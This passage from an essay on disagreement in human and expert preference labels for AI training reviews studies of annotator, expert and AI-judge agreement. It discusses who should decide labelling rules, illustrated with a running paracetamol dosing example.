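Kraus and Kroll reject the idea that every answer to a subjective question is equally valid, because some noise remains in any set of labels. They place labelling tasks on a scale from things anyone can observe to personal judgments. Anyone can observe how often a name appears in a document, so a disagreement means somebody made a mistake. Tasks in the middle involve patterns that guidelines can define fairly well but that leave room for real ambiguity. Judgments at the far end, such as whether a remark is sexist, draw on a person's own experience and beliefs. The paracetamol pair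 contains all three kinds. Anyone can read the number of tablets, a guideline could define an adequate warning, and whether the sympathy is welcome depends on the reader.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, examined whether disagreement comes from the pairs, the annotators or the form of the question. They used 720 prompts, each with two responses, from a dataset Anthropic released. Two annotators from a group of 33 graduate students labelled each item. The students rated each response separately from 1 to 5 and, at another time, compared the two directly.

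When two students compared responses directly, they made the same choice 59% of the time. A single student's direct choice matched the preference implied by their own ratings only 60% of the time. The gap is somewhat larger after correcting for chance (agreement was 0.50 for one student across the two formats and 0.40 for two students in the same format), but changing the question format still affected the labels nearly as much as changing the student.

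The items that caused large disagreements also changed with the format. On a scale where 1 means both formats divided people on exactly the same items, the overlap was 0.25. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous for everyone, and that the design of the task matters more than the item.

That conclusion may be too strong. With only two labels per item, one lapse can turn a clear item into an ambiguous one, so the overlap would be low even if the format made no difference. The students never repeated the same format, so the study couldn't show how much their answers drift anyway. The repeated choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed that this drift can be large. The researchers also asked about "quality" without defining it, to encourage personal interpretations, and some of the disagreement must come from that.

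Dsouza and Kovatchev also compared these items with the ones on which pairs of language models disagreed, and found an overlap below 0.07. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the study used the probabilities they assigned to each response instead of asking them to judge. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that two models will disagree on the pairs that divide people. If they don't, a developer who uses disagreement between models to find divisive pairs will select the wrong ones.

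Whichever explanation is right, a developer cannot tell from one label, or from two conflicting ones, whether a pair has a correct answer. Distinguishing mistakes from differences in values takes further evidence, such as whether people change their minds once they know about an error.

### Recording opinions or applying a rule

Some of the confusion comes from asking people which response is "better" without telling them whether to use their own opinions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways of asking. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own view because the developer wants to know what people think. In prescriptive annotation, they apply the developer's written rule, whether or not they agree with it.

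The researchers showed how much this matters with 200 Twitter posts and 60 annotators, whom they divided at random into three groups of 20. Each group decided which posts were hateful:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel that the post is hateful? | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (with detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |
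| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (with a short definition only) | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement. Annotators given only a short definition disagreed as much as those who gave their own opinion, probably because they too relied on their own opinions. Many preference tasks resemble the short-definition case, because annotators get a word such as "helpful" or "quality" and each decides what it means.

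People's agreement under the guidelines shows only that they could apply a rule consistently. It doesn't show that they had disagreed only because the question was vague. Kraus and Kroll retell a warning from research on television violence, in which a team worked hard to get its labellers to agree. The labellers did agree, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about crime. Aroyo and Welty give a similar example, in which the guidelines treated locations as fixed, so a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky had left Washington to escape the chaos counted as placing her in Washington.

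When annotators apply a rule, a disagreement shows that somebody misapplied it or that the rule is unclear, and the developer can correct the label or rewrite the rule. When annotators give their own opinions, a disagreement may be what the developer wanted to record, although it could still be a mistake. Röttger and colleagues think the worst choice is not to decide between the two approaches, because the labels then neither reflect people's opinions properly nor follow a single standard.

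This gives the expert a clearer job. Suppose the developer adopts the rule that a response with a dangerous dose always loses to one with a safe dose. The pharmacist can then settle the paracetamol pair, because twelve tablets is dangerous and eight is within the usual limit for adults. The annotator who preferred the long answer for its warning has misapplied the rule, even if the preference was sincere.

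But the rule that doses outrank warnings was the developer's decision, not something the pharmacist discovered. The developer could also have required a winning response to mention urgent symptoms. Rules also have gaps. A response might give the standard dose limit without mentioning that some people, such as those with liver disease, may need a lower one. The pharmacist can explain how serious the omission is, but whoever wrote the rule has to decide whether it makes the dose "dangerous".

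### Does knowing more give anyone the right to decide?

Someone has to choose the rule, and the political philosopher David Estlund gives a reason not to assume that it should be the experts. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he grants that some political decisions are better than others, and that some people know better than the rest of us which ones they are, but he denies that this knowledge entitles them to rule. He calls the move from "she knows best" to "she should be in charge" the expert/boss fallacy.

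Estlund argues that authority over people needs a justification that all reasonable points of view could accept, and that reasonable people disagree about who is wise. This is less of a problem for paracetamol doses, because others can check a pharmacist's claims against evidence they accept. It is a much bigger problem for questions such as how far a chatbot should comfort people or warn them, where whoever chooses the expert has probably already decided on an answer.

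Estlund's argument is weaker for preference labels than for the laws he writes about, but it still applies. People must obey laws, whereas nobody has to obey a preference label. A developer can hire whichever adjudicator it likes, and users who dislike the result can often go elsewhere. Still, a pharmacist who settles thousands of disputes about tone shapes how a chatbot talks to many people who never agreed to that pharmacist's taste, and knowing more about medicines doesn't justify that influence.

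Defenders of experts can reply that pharmacists have professional duties as well as knowledge. They must put patients' safety first, respect confidentiality, and refuse to supply a medicine when the risk is too great. These duties require value judgments that society expects pharmacists to make. Unlike a crowd worker or a language model, a pharmacist who makes them badly can lose the right to practise. So a pharmacist has some standing to insist that a dangerous dose in a response should outweigh its friendly tone.

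No individual pharmacist invented that priority, and I find the reply works best where a profession has settled such a question in public. It works less well where a profession is divided, as psychiatrists are when they judge the same response from conflicting frameworks. The reply also supports Estlund in one respect, because professionals' standing comes from laws and duties that other people can enforce, not from knowledge alone. Even that standing has limits, since a competent adult can refuse an operation even if the doctor knows far better what it will do.

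### A policy, a population or the user

If expertise doesn't settle who should choose, the developer could choose through a written policy. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents about how their models should behave. A policy makes labels consistent, and if it is published, people outside the company can read it and object to it, though publication doesn't give them a vote. Röttger and colleagues note that a whistleblower had to leak the 300-page guidelines that Facebook's moderators were using in 2021. They also warn that whoever writes the rules may overlook minority views if marginalised people aren't involved.

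The developer could instead ask the people whom the chatbot affects. They have a better claim than an expert to settle the dispute, but the developer first has to decide who they are, and they are not always the users. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of harassment aimed at women journalists in which women journalists did the labelling. That seems right, since asking users in general would include the harassers. In practice, developers often ask whoever is available. Högberg and colleagues note that OpenAI relied on 40 contractors to align a GPT-3 model and admitted that the contractors did not represent everyone the model would affect.

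A proper survey also costs too much to run on every dispute. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite surveyed 641 people but covered only 15 posts. A developer could use surveys to choose general rules, such as how long an answer to a simple health question should normally be, and then have annotators apply them. Any single rule will still disappoint the minority.

For many disputes, the obvious person to ask is the user. Zhang and colleagues found that verbosity, format and complexity are among the common causes of disagreement, and in an ordinary conversation these mostly affect the person reading the answer. Someone who wants the paracetamol limit in one line can ask for it without affecting anyone else. The developer still needs a default for people who don't state a preference, but the default matters less if users can easily change it.

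The user's authority is weaker when others bear the consequences, as when an owner wants advice on hitting their dog. It is also weaker when the user doesn't know what they are choosing. A person who picks the long answer for its kindness, without realising that twelve tablets could destroy their liver, has not chosen to take that risk.

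## How far experts agree with one another

A pharmacist's verdict on a disputed pair is more reliable if other pharmacists would have given the same one. The developer has to ask a second expert to learn how much of a verdict reflects the profession's shared judgment and how much is particular to the individual. Several recent studies have put the same questions to more than one expert, in fields from law to psychiatry.

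### Whole pieces of work and single criteria

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, covered the widest range of work. Experts in each occupation compared a human professional's work with an AI model's without being told which was which. The tasks took a professional seven hours on average, and each comparison took over an hour. Two experts who judged the same work agreed 70.8% of the time. An automated grader that OpenAI built on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time.

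The 70.8% is an average score that gives credit for ties, so it differs slightly from the share of comparisons on which two experts picked the same winner. Patwardhan and colleagues gave full credit for identical verdicts, half credit when one expert picked a winner and the other called a tie, and no credit for opposite winners. Half credit is reasonable, since an undecided expert who flipped a coin would match the other half the time. But two ties also get full credit, even though two undecided experts flipping coins would match only half the time. If both experts called a tie on 4% of comparisons, for example, the measure would be two percentage points higher than agreement on a forced choice.

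The figure also depends on which models did the work. Experts agreed more when judging weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's, so repeating the study with today's models could give a different figure.

Agreement was similar on AI-written research reports. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three people compare each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428 overall. Kappa ranged from 0.503 on law and regulation to 0.348 on the arts, or about 75% and 67% raw agreement if either report was equally likely to win.

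The researchers suggest that claims about law are easier to verify than judgments about art. That is plausible, but their experts were 16 people with at least a master's degree who rotated across queries, so the figure for law does not show how often lawyers agree. The researchers had also discarded reports with evident factual errors and kept only the two best for each query, which removed many of the differences that experts would most easily have agreed on.

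Physicians who mark answers in HealthBench judge only whether one response meets one criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites agreement of 55% to 75% from the original benchmark paper, but in the labels it analysed, physicians split on only 22.5% of cases. Nearly all the cases had exactly two physicians, so raw agreement must have been about 78%.

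The lower range probably comes from a measure that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, like the one on which Hisada and colleagues' two physicians scored 0.756. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so two physicians marking criteria at random at that rate would agree 65% of the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.36, so the 78% doesn't show that physicians agree more than the people who compared research reports. The lower kappa doesn't show that they agree less either, because marking one criterion is a very different task from choosing between two long reports.

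### What 71% agreement implies about accuracy

Experts can be right more often than they agree, because a mistake by either of them is enough to produce a disagreement. Suppose one response in every pair really is better, each expert picks it with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement, a, is

a = p² + (1 − p)²

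Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives 2a − 1 = (2p − 1)², and therefore

p = ½(1 + √(2a − 1))

An agreement of 71% implies that each expert is right about 82% of the time, assuming that experts do better than chance.

If two judges have different accuracies, p and q, the same reasoning gives 2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1), where a is their rate of agreement. If experts are right 82% of the time, the GDPval grader's 65.7% agreement with them implies that it is right about 74% of the time. The five-point gap in agreement therefore corresponds to an eight-point gap in accuracy. Both numbers are approximate because of the ties.

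The formula also shows that a model can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. Lv and colleagues make the common mistake of calling their experts' 71.4% agreement a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels. If each expert is right 83% of the time, as the formula implies, a model that always chose the better report would match a single expert on 83% of pairs and the majority of three on 92%. Even if there were no correct answer, a model that always chose the more popular report would match individual experts more often than they match each other. The 65.7% reached by Lv and colleagues' own model therefore leaves more room for improvement than they suggest.

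The estimate of 82% for the GDPval experts is optimistic, though, because some pairs are harder than others. If experts were always right on 42% of pairs and could only guess on the other 58%, they would agree on all of the easy pairs and half of the hard ones. That would also give 71% agreement, but they would be right only 71% of the time. As long as experts do no worse than chance on any pair, 71% agreement means their accuracy is between 71% and 82%.

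Accuracy can be even lower if some pairs mislead most annotators. In the earlier example, annotators are right on 90% of easy pairs and 10% of misleading ones, so two annotators agree 82% of the time on both kinds. From that agreement rate, the formula estimates an accuracy of 90%, but the true figure is 70%. Experts are less easily misled in their own field, but two pharmacists who learned the same outdated advice will both repeat it.

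If neither response is better, the result doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose 82% of pharmacists prefer a gentle tone and 18% prefer a direct one. Two chosen at random will agree about 70% of the time, but the 82% is the share who prefer a gentle tone, not how often pharmacists are right.

### Lawyers and the longer document

Testing this reasoning requires pairs with a right answer known in advance. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to build such pairs for legal work. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to complete 30 tasks from commercial practice, producing work that was excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as precision and depth of analysis. They then asked 51 lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, to choose between outputs of different levels. The lawyers chose the output meant to be better in 66.9% of 1,530 comparisons.

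Two lawyers rarely saw the same pair of outputs, because the researchers had generated 50 versions of each. So the researchers compared each lawyer's choice with the majority choice of the other lawyers who had compared the same two quality levels on the same task. The choices matched 66.2% of the time.

The formula needs adapting because the observed 66.2% measures agreement with a majority, not with one other person. Each lawyer's choice was compared with those of about 16 others. If every lawyer independently picked the intended output 66.9% of the time, a majority of 16 would pick it about 91% of the time, with ties broken at random. A lawyer would then match that majority in about 64% of cases (0.669 × 0.91 + 0.331 × 0.09). The observed figure is well within the margin of error.

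So the lawyers agreed about as often as independent judges of that accuracy would. But it is less clear whether they were agreeing about quality or length, since the output meant to be better was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons. To separate the two, the researchers generated new versions of the weaker outputs that were longer than the excellent ones, and asked 12 of the lawyers to redo 300 of their earlier comparisons with these versions. The lawyers preferred the excellent output 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% originally.

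The lawyers may have agreed with one another and matched the intended order because they liked longer documents, without noticing much of what the researchers had meant to vary. But length can also be part of the quality of legal work, because a careful memo covers more exceptions. The rewriting may also have improved the weaker outputs in other ways. Yang and colleagues estimate that lawyers would prefer the better output 57.0% of the time if length favoured neither side. This assumes that being longer helps the excellent output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. Agreement between the lawyers cannot show whether they share a skill in judging legal work or a habit of preferring longer documents.

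Detailed criteria did not solve the problem. On other tasks, the same lawyers scored outputs against criteria written by legal experts. Different lawyers' scores for the same output had a reliability of 0.442, which the researchers call moderate, but the scores ranked the output intended to be better first only 54.2% of the time. About three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties, so the lawyers could agree that both documents covered a point without giving much indication of which was better. The criteria may have been poorly suited to these outputs, or the intended order may have been a poor guide to legal quality.

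### Three psychiatrists

Mental health is a harder case because there is often no outside standard to check the experts against. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The researchers wrote the users' messages themselves, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. The psychiatrists did not know which model wrote each response.

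They rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors. Before they started, they spent 90 minutes going through the scales together, rating practice examples and discussing their differences. This is more preparation than many annotators get, but their agreement was still poor:

| Factor | ICC for one psychiatrist | ICC for the average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
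| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

Even on active listening, less than 30% of the variance in individual ratings came from differences between the responses. Averaging the three ratings gives a more stable score, but the researchers object that the average may not match any individual psychiatrist's view of good care.

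The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts. Their ratings deviated by an average of 0.602 points on the first and 0.598 on the second, compared with 0.461 on responses that might punish behaviour related to ADHD. Jafari and colleagues stress that experts agree least where mistakes are most dangerous. The pattern is worrying, but the difference is modest for a five-point scale. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between the suicide and ADHD categories runs from 0.024 to 0.256 points.

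Agreement was lowest on the "boundaries" factor, which concerns how clearly a response states the limits of an AI model. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 responses (92%) a 2. Another, Expert A, mostly used 3, 4 and 5, and averaged 3.82 against C's 2.13. C gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that A rated 4, which is close to C's overall rate of 92%, so C's ratings varied little with A's. The negative alpha therefore seems to come mostly from a large, steady gap between the two psychiatrists' ratings, and doesn't show that C disliked the particular responses that A liked.

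A consistent gap between raters' scores does less harm to pairwise preferences, because A and C can still rank the responses in the same order. On boundaries, though, C would call most pairs a tie, while A might see a clear winner. A developer with a disputed pair wants to know how often the psychiatrists would have chosen different responses, and the ratings alone do not show this.

### What the interviews add

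Each psychiatrist explained their approach in an interview after finishing the ratings. Expert A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and was fairly lenient if it could not. Expert B cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because someone who gets a safe but cold reply may close the chat and not seek help again. Expert C cared about the user's culture and circumstances. Because the model has no access to these, C gave high marks for boundaries only when a response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

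Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are coherent clinical philosophies and that neither training nor adjudication would remove the differences. They argue that more discussion might bring the ratings closer together, but only because the psychiatrists had started to conform to one another. Expert B said "There's no blood test for a good response" and denied that there was a hidden answer to find.

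The interviews make it hard to attribute the gap on boundaries to carelessness. But A and C may just have needed a clearer instruction about whether a response must say outright that it comes from an AI. A developer could settle that with one sentence in the guidelines, and the ratings from A and C would probably move much closer together. They might still disagree about whether the rule was a good one, but that raises the separate question of who has the authority to set it.

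The evidence that C was consistently the strictest is also weaker than it looks. C gave the highest scores on both harm factors, averaging 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that C saw more danger in the responses, which would fit with C's low marks for their quality. But they also describe 5 as the best score on every factor. If that applied to harm as well, C saw less danger than the other two did.

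There are other reasons not to generalise from these three psychiatrists. The researchers chose them to represent different specialties and theoretical orientations, so they probably disagreed more than three chosen at random would. None of them rated the same response twice, so some of the disagreement could be inconsistency in each person's own ratings. The study shows that trained, well-prepared experts can disagree badly, but it is much weaker evidence about how often they do.

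### Nearly 200 physicians

Borgohain and Mariathas seem at first to have found the opposite. They analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians in HealthBench. They estimated that the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variance in these judgments and the criterion explained 15.8%. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%.

The 2.4% is the share of the variance that comes from the raters, not from the responses, so it is not comparable with the psychiatrists' ICCs. It is low because most of the physicians marked criteria as met at similar rates overall.

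HealthBench's design makes this more likely. A physician who can answer only yes or no to a specific criterion has less room to be generally strict than a psychiatrist who must decide whether a response's empathy deserves a 3 or a 4. The estimate also covers 186 physicians, so a few unusually strict ones barely affect it, whereas Expert C was one of only three psychiatrists.

But physicians can be equally lenient overall and still disagree about individual responses. Suppose two physicians mark 100 responses, half of them blunt and half gentle. One accepts only the blunt responses and the other only the gentle ones. Both accept 50, so the physician's identity explains none of the variance, yet they disagree on every response. A small physician effect therefore rules out large differences in leniency, but not large differences in judgment about particular cases.

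Borgohain and Mariathas found a sign of such differences when their analysis allowed for physicians being stricter on some criteria than on others. About half of the variance they had attributed to the criteria then shifted to combinations of physician and criterion. This suggests that physicians interpret the same criterion in consistently different ways, much as Experts A and C did with boundaries, and that these differences matter more than physicians' general leniency.

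Part of the large residual reflects real differences between responses, because some meet a criterion and others don't, and physicians often agree on which do. For yes-or-no labels, the variance between two physicians marking the same case is half the rate at which they disagree, or about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. Disagreement therefore accounts for roughly 61% of the variance, so at least 20 points of the 81.8% residual must come from real differences between the responses. The rest could come from physicians weighing a case differently or from a physician who would answer differently on another day. No physician marked the same case twice, so nobody can separate the two. In a study of breast biopsies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who looked again at cases with abnormal cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

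### Missing information and medical uncertainty

Borgohain and Mariathas also examined whether physicians disagree more when the medicine itself is uncertain. A separate group process had labelled some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the prompt lacked information or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Disagreement was therefore about twice as common, and the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high. For prompts separately labelled as lacking enough context, the odds were 1.56 times as high.

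When the only uncertainty was in medical knowledge, physicians disagreed on 13.4% of cases, almost the same as when there was no uncertainty, perhaps because they find it easy to agree that a response should admit the uncertainty. The criteria may also have differed between the groups of cases. Disagreement was lowest on criteria about hedging, at 19.2%, and highest on criteria about asking for more context, at 30.0%, so the criteria used for incomplete prompts may be harder to mark.

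The type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, so a developer couldn't remove most disagreement by writing fuller prompts. The developer also couldn't easily predict which cases would divide physicians, since a model that used features such as response length and the wording of the criterion reached an AUROC of only 0.58.

Missing information may explain some of the psychiatrists' disagreement. They saw one message and one reply, with no history and often little information about the user. Expert B said that raters have to imagine the person receiving the response and may imagine different people. If Expert B pictured a lonely teenager and Expert A pictured an adult already in treatment, they could disagree about a response while sharing a view of good care. The researchers could test this by giving the psychiatrists the same short description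 of the user and seeing whether their ratings moved closer together.

Pharmacists judging the paracetamol pair would face a milder version of this problem, because the user mentions only back pain. One pharmacist may imagine someone with liver disease and want a warning, while another imagines a healthy adult and finds the warning unnecessary. Before treating this as a disagreement about how cautious to be, the developer should tell both pharmacists who the answer is for.

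### Stated criteria and actual scores

The criteria experts give may not describe how they actually judge, so asking for them may not reveal why experts disagree. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* tested this with three language technology researchers and six IT professionals. They scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents, rating six qualities such as technical validity and market size. They then described their backgrounds and how they had scored each quality.

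The researchers used this information to edit a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, for each expert to predict that person's scores. With only the expert's background, the copies predicted the exact score between 20% and 39% of the time. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, made no difference for one and raised it for one. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 31.7% to 18.3%. With the expert's explanations of example scores added as well, accuracy was again below the background-only level for seven experts.

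The researchers suggest that experts rely partly on experience they cannot put into words. They also note that the experts wrote their criteria after scoring, so the criteria may be after-the-fact justifications. The same doubt applies to the psychiatrists' clinical philosophies, since their interviews also came after rating. But a small model may have been unable to use good criteria, and the editing method was designed mainly for changing facts rather than styles of judgment. Fine-tuning on an expert's scores worked much better than editing for some experts and slightly worse for others. For one expert, the fine-tuned model reached 45.9%, compared with 20.3% for the edited one.

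A more direct test would leave out the model. One psychiatrist could write down their criteria before seeing any responses, and a colleague could use them to predict the first psychiatrist's choices on new pairs. If the colleague predicted well, the criteria would capture much of the difference between the two psychiatrists' judgments. If not, the developer would learn more about how the first psychiatrist judges by collecting more of their choices than by asking for a longer explanation.

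## Telling a mistake from a difference in values

When two experts choose different responses, the labels don't show whether one of them made a mistake or they have different values. The developer should treat the two cases differently, because correcting a mistake improves the label, while overruling an expert over a difference in values only replaces one person's priorities with another's. Every position on adjudication therefore assumes that somebody can tell the two apart, or that the distinction rarely matters.

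### Judges that notice the same things

The largest attempt to separate mistakes from differences in values concerns AI judges. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide a judge's decision into perception, or how it compares two responses on individual attributes, and prioritisation, or how much each attribute counts towards the final choice. They collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public sources. For every pair, 21 AI judges chose a winner and said which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as factual accuracy, warmth and verbosity. The judges compared one attribute at a time and saw each pair in both orders, which took 182.7 million calls.

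An attribute comparison counted only if both judges gave the same answer in both orders. The main analysis also excluded two very small models that picked whichever response came second about 80% of the time. Pairs of the remaining 19 judges agreed on 91.9% of attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner, and on 85.9% when they chose different winners. In one case, the judges split 8–11 over two home workout plans. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found the first more insightful.

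That looks like a difference in values, but the 85.9% covers only clear-cut comparisons. When two judges chose different winners, both gave a consistent answer on just 22% of the attributes. The judges also chose the overall winner only once, in one order, so the researchers filtered out unstable attribute judgments but not unstable choices of winner. Without that filter, the judges agreed on attributes 76.5% of the time and on winners 76.7% on the same pairs. They seem to share a view of the obvious differences between responses, but they agree much less about whether a difference exists at all.

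### What the weights measure

Cao and colleagues estimated each judge's priorities with a logistic model:

P(judge chooses A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d is 1 if the judge finds that response A has more of an attribute, −1 if B has more, and 0 if the judge gives no consistent answer. Each w is the weight of that attribute for that judge, b is a general leaning towards A, and σ is the logistic function from the reward model's loss.

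Suppose A is the long paracetamol answer, b is 0, and only accuracy, warmth and completeness matter. One judge finds the long answer warmer and more complete but less accurate. It gives accuracy a weight of 2 and the other two attributes 0.5 each, so its sum is −2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = −1 and it chooses the long answer with a probability of 27%. A second judge notices the same differences but gives all three attributes a weight of 0.5, so its sum is 0.5 and its probability is 62%. A third judge has the same weights as the first but misses the wrong dose, so its d for accuracy is 0, its sum is 1 and its probability is 73%. The second and third judges both favour the long answer, the second because of its priorities and the third because of a mistake.

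Each judge's fitted weights were stable, with an estimated reliability between 0.911 and 0.986 when the researchers fitted them on separate halves of the data. But the average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.609. In a simulation where every judge had the same true weights, the correlation was 0.944, so sampling noise explains little of the difference. The weights still differed when the researchers fitted them all to one shared set of attribute judgments, with a correlation of 0.575. For example, Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

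A stable weight may reflect a consistent bias rather than a value. It describes which choices go together with which attribute judgments, and the researchers say that it doesn't describe the judge's internal computation. Many attributes overlap, so the fitted model can divide the credit between them in more than one way. With the shared attribute judgments, the largest positive weight for Mistral-Small-24B was on formatting, which few people would defend as a principle. The fitted model also assumes that a judge has the same priorities for a poem as for a medical question. It records only which response has more of an attribute, not how much more, so twelve tablets and a misspelt brand name would both count as −1 on accuracy.

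When two judges had both resolved at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. This is fairly direct evidence of different priorities, but it could also reflect unmeasured qualities, the size of the differences, or noise in the single choice of winner. With at least 40 shared attributes, the figure fell to 7.5%, though response pairs with so many clear differences may also be easier to judge.

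### Disputes about facts remain

Agreement was well below the 85.9% average on the attributes that matter most here. Across all 21 judges, those that chose different winners agreed on final-answer correctness only 66.0% of the time and on factual accuracy 64.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These attributes have little weight in the average because it pools every comparison that both judges resolved. In disputes, both judges resolved verbosity 44% of the time but final-answer correctness only 10% of the time, so verbosity counts for more than four times as much.

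It is also telling how agreement changes between pairs on which two judges chose the same winner and pairs on which they did not:

| Attribute | Agreement, same winner | Agreement, different winners |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Specificity | 92.6% | 89.7% |
| Harmfulness | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| Factual accuracy | 86.9% | 64.2% |
| Final-answer correctness | 91.9% | 66.0% |

Judges agree about which response is longer whether or not they prefer the same one, but their agreement about which is correct falls by more than 20 points when their preferences differ. If differing priorities explained most disputes, agreement about correctness should have been as stable as agreement about length. The judges may call a response accurate because they already like it, as people may do when they rate correctness. Even then, they are making conflicting claims that somebody could check.

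Cao and colleagues also kept each judge's attribute judgments fixed and fitted new weights to the reference labels of each dataset. This raised average agreement with those labels on unseen pairs from 66.5% to 72.0%. Much of the gain came from one dataset in which a plain correct response was always paired with an elaborate wrong one, so style predicted the label. Without that dataset, the average gain was 4.0 points. On JudgeBench, whose labels rest on correctness, agreement fell slightly on average, and for Kimi K3 it fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. Some weak judges improved there, and the test had only 154 pairs. Still, the result makes sense, because fitting new weights to someone's taste doesn't supply facts that the judge missed.

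In the human part of the study, seven people judged only 23 pairs, 21 of which the researchers had picked because the AI judges disagreed about them. On those 21, the raters agreed on the winner 57.6% of the time and on the attributes 92.8% of the time. They answered only two or three attribute questions per pair, on pairs selected to make the differences easy to inspect. They also chose a winner before considering the attributes, which may have influenced their answers. The researchers say the results show that the pattern can occur in people, not how common it is.

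### Would the annotator stand by the reason?

One way to separate errors from legitimate variation is to ask annotators why they chose a label, and later ask whether the reason still holds. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *VariErr NLI*, where the task was to decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label. At least a month later, they judged all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if none of the people who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

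By this rule, 129 of the 878 distinct labels (15%) were errors. Removing them raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50 and reduced the average number of labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, so mistakes explained some of the apparent variety, but much of it remained. When the researchers instead kept only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, alpha reached 0.69 and the average fell to 1.28. This stricter rule probably removed both mistakes that the annotators hadn't noticed and unusual but sensible readings.

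One item shows how hard the boundary is to draw. The text says that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each preprint, and the statement says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because the text gives a price in cents, but later rejected that explanation. The label counts as an error because that annotator withdrew it, even though two of the others, half the panel, accepted the explanation.

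Outsiders also had trouble predicting which labels an author would withdraw. Of the 100 labels whose explanations had the least support from the other annotators, the original authors had withdrawn 47. GPT-4, by now an old model, read the explanations and listed 100 suspected errors, of which 46 had been withdrawn. The top 100 in a ranking based on the labels of 100 crowd workers included 35. All three lists did much better than a random one, which would contain 15, but more than half of the labels on each were ones that somebody still defended.

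An annotator could explain a preference label by writing, "I chose the long answer because it gives fuller and safer advice." If they later read a colleague's note about the twelve tablets and reject their own reason, the original choice was probably a mistake. If they accept the colleague's point but still think the warning about bladder control matters more, the disagreement is about values. The test fails when the annotator believes that twelve tablets is the limit, because they will approve "safer advice" again when they reread it a month later. People can also write a respectable reason for a choice they made out of habit. And an annotator may drop a good reason after reading a more confident one, though anonymity makes this less likely.

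### Letting the two sides talk

Discussion lets people challenge each other's reasons directly. If the dispute rests on a mistake, one side should be able to point to something in the response or a source that shows it, and the other side should recognise it. If the dispute rests on values, each side should be able to explain the other's reasons accurately and still disagree.

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, tested this with 316 online workers. Some workers decided whether product reviews were sarcastic. Others used a written definition to decide whether a sentence said that a person had lived or died in a place. After labelling alone, the workers formed groups of three with one dissenter and discussed each case in writing over two rounds. Each then privately chose a label or answered "irresolvable". A case counted as resolved only if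 all three ended up with the same label.

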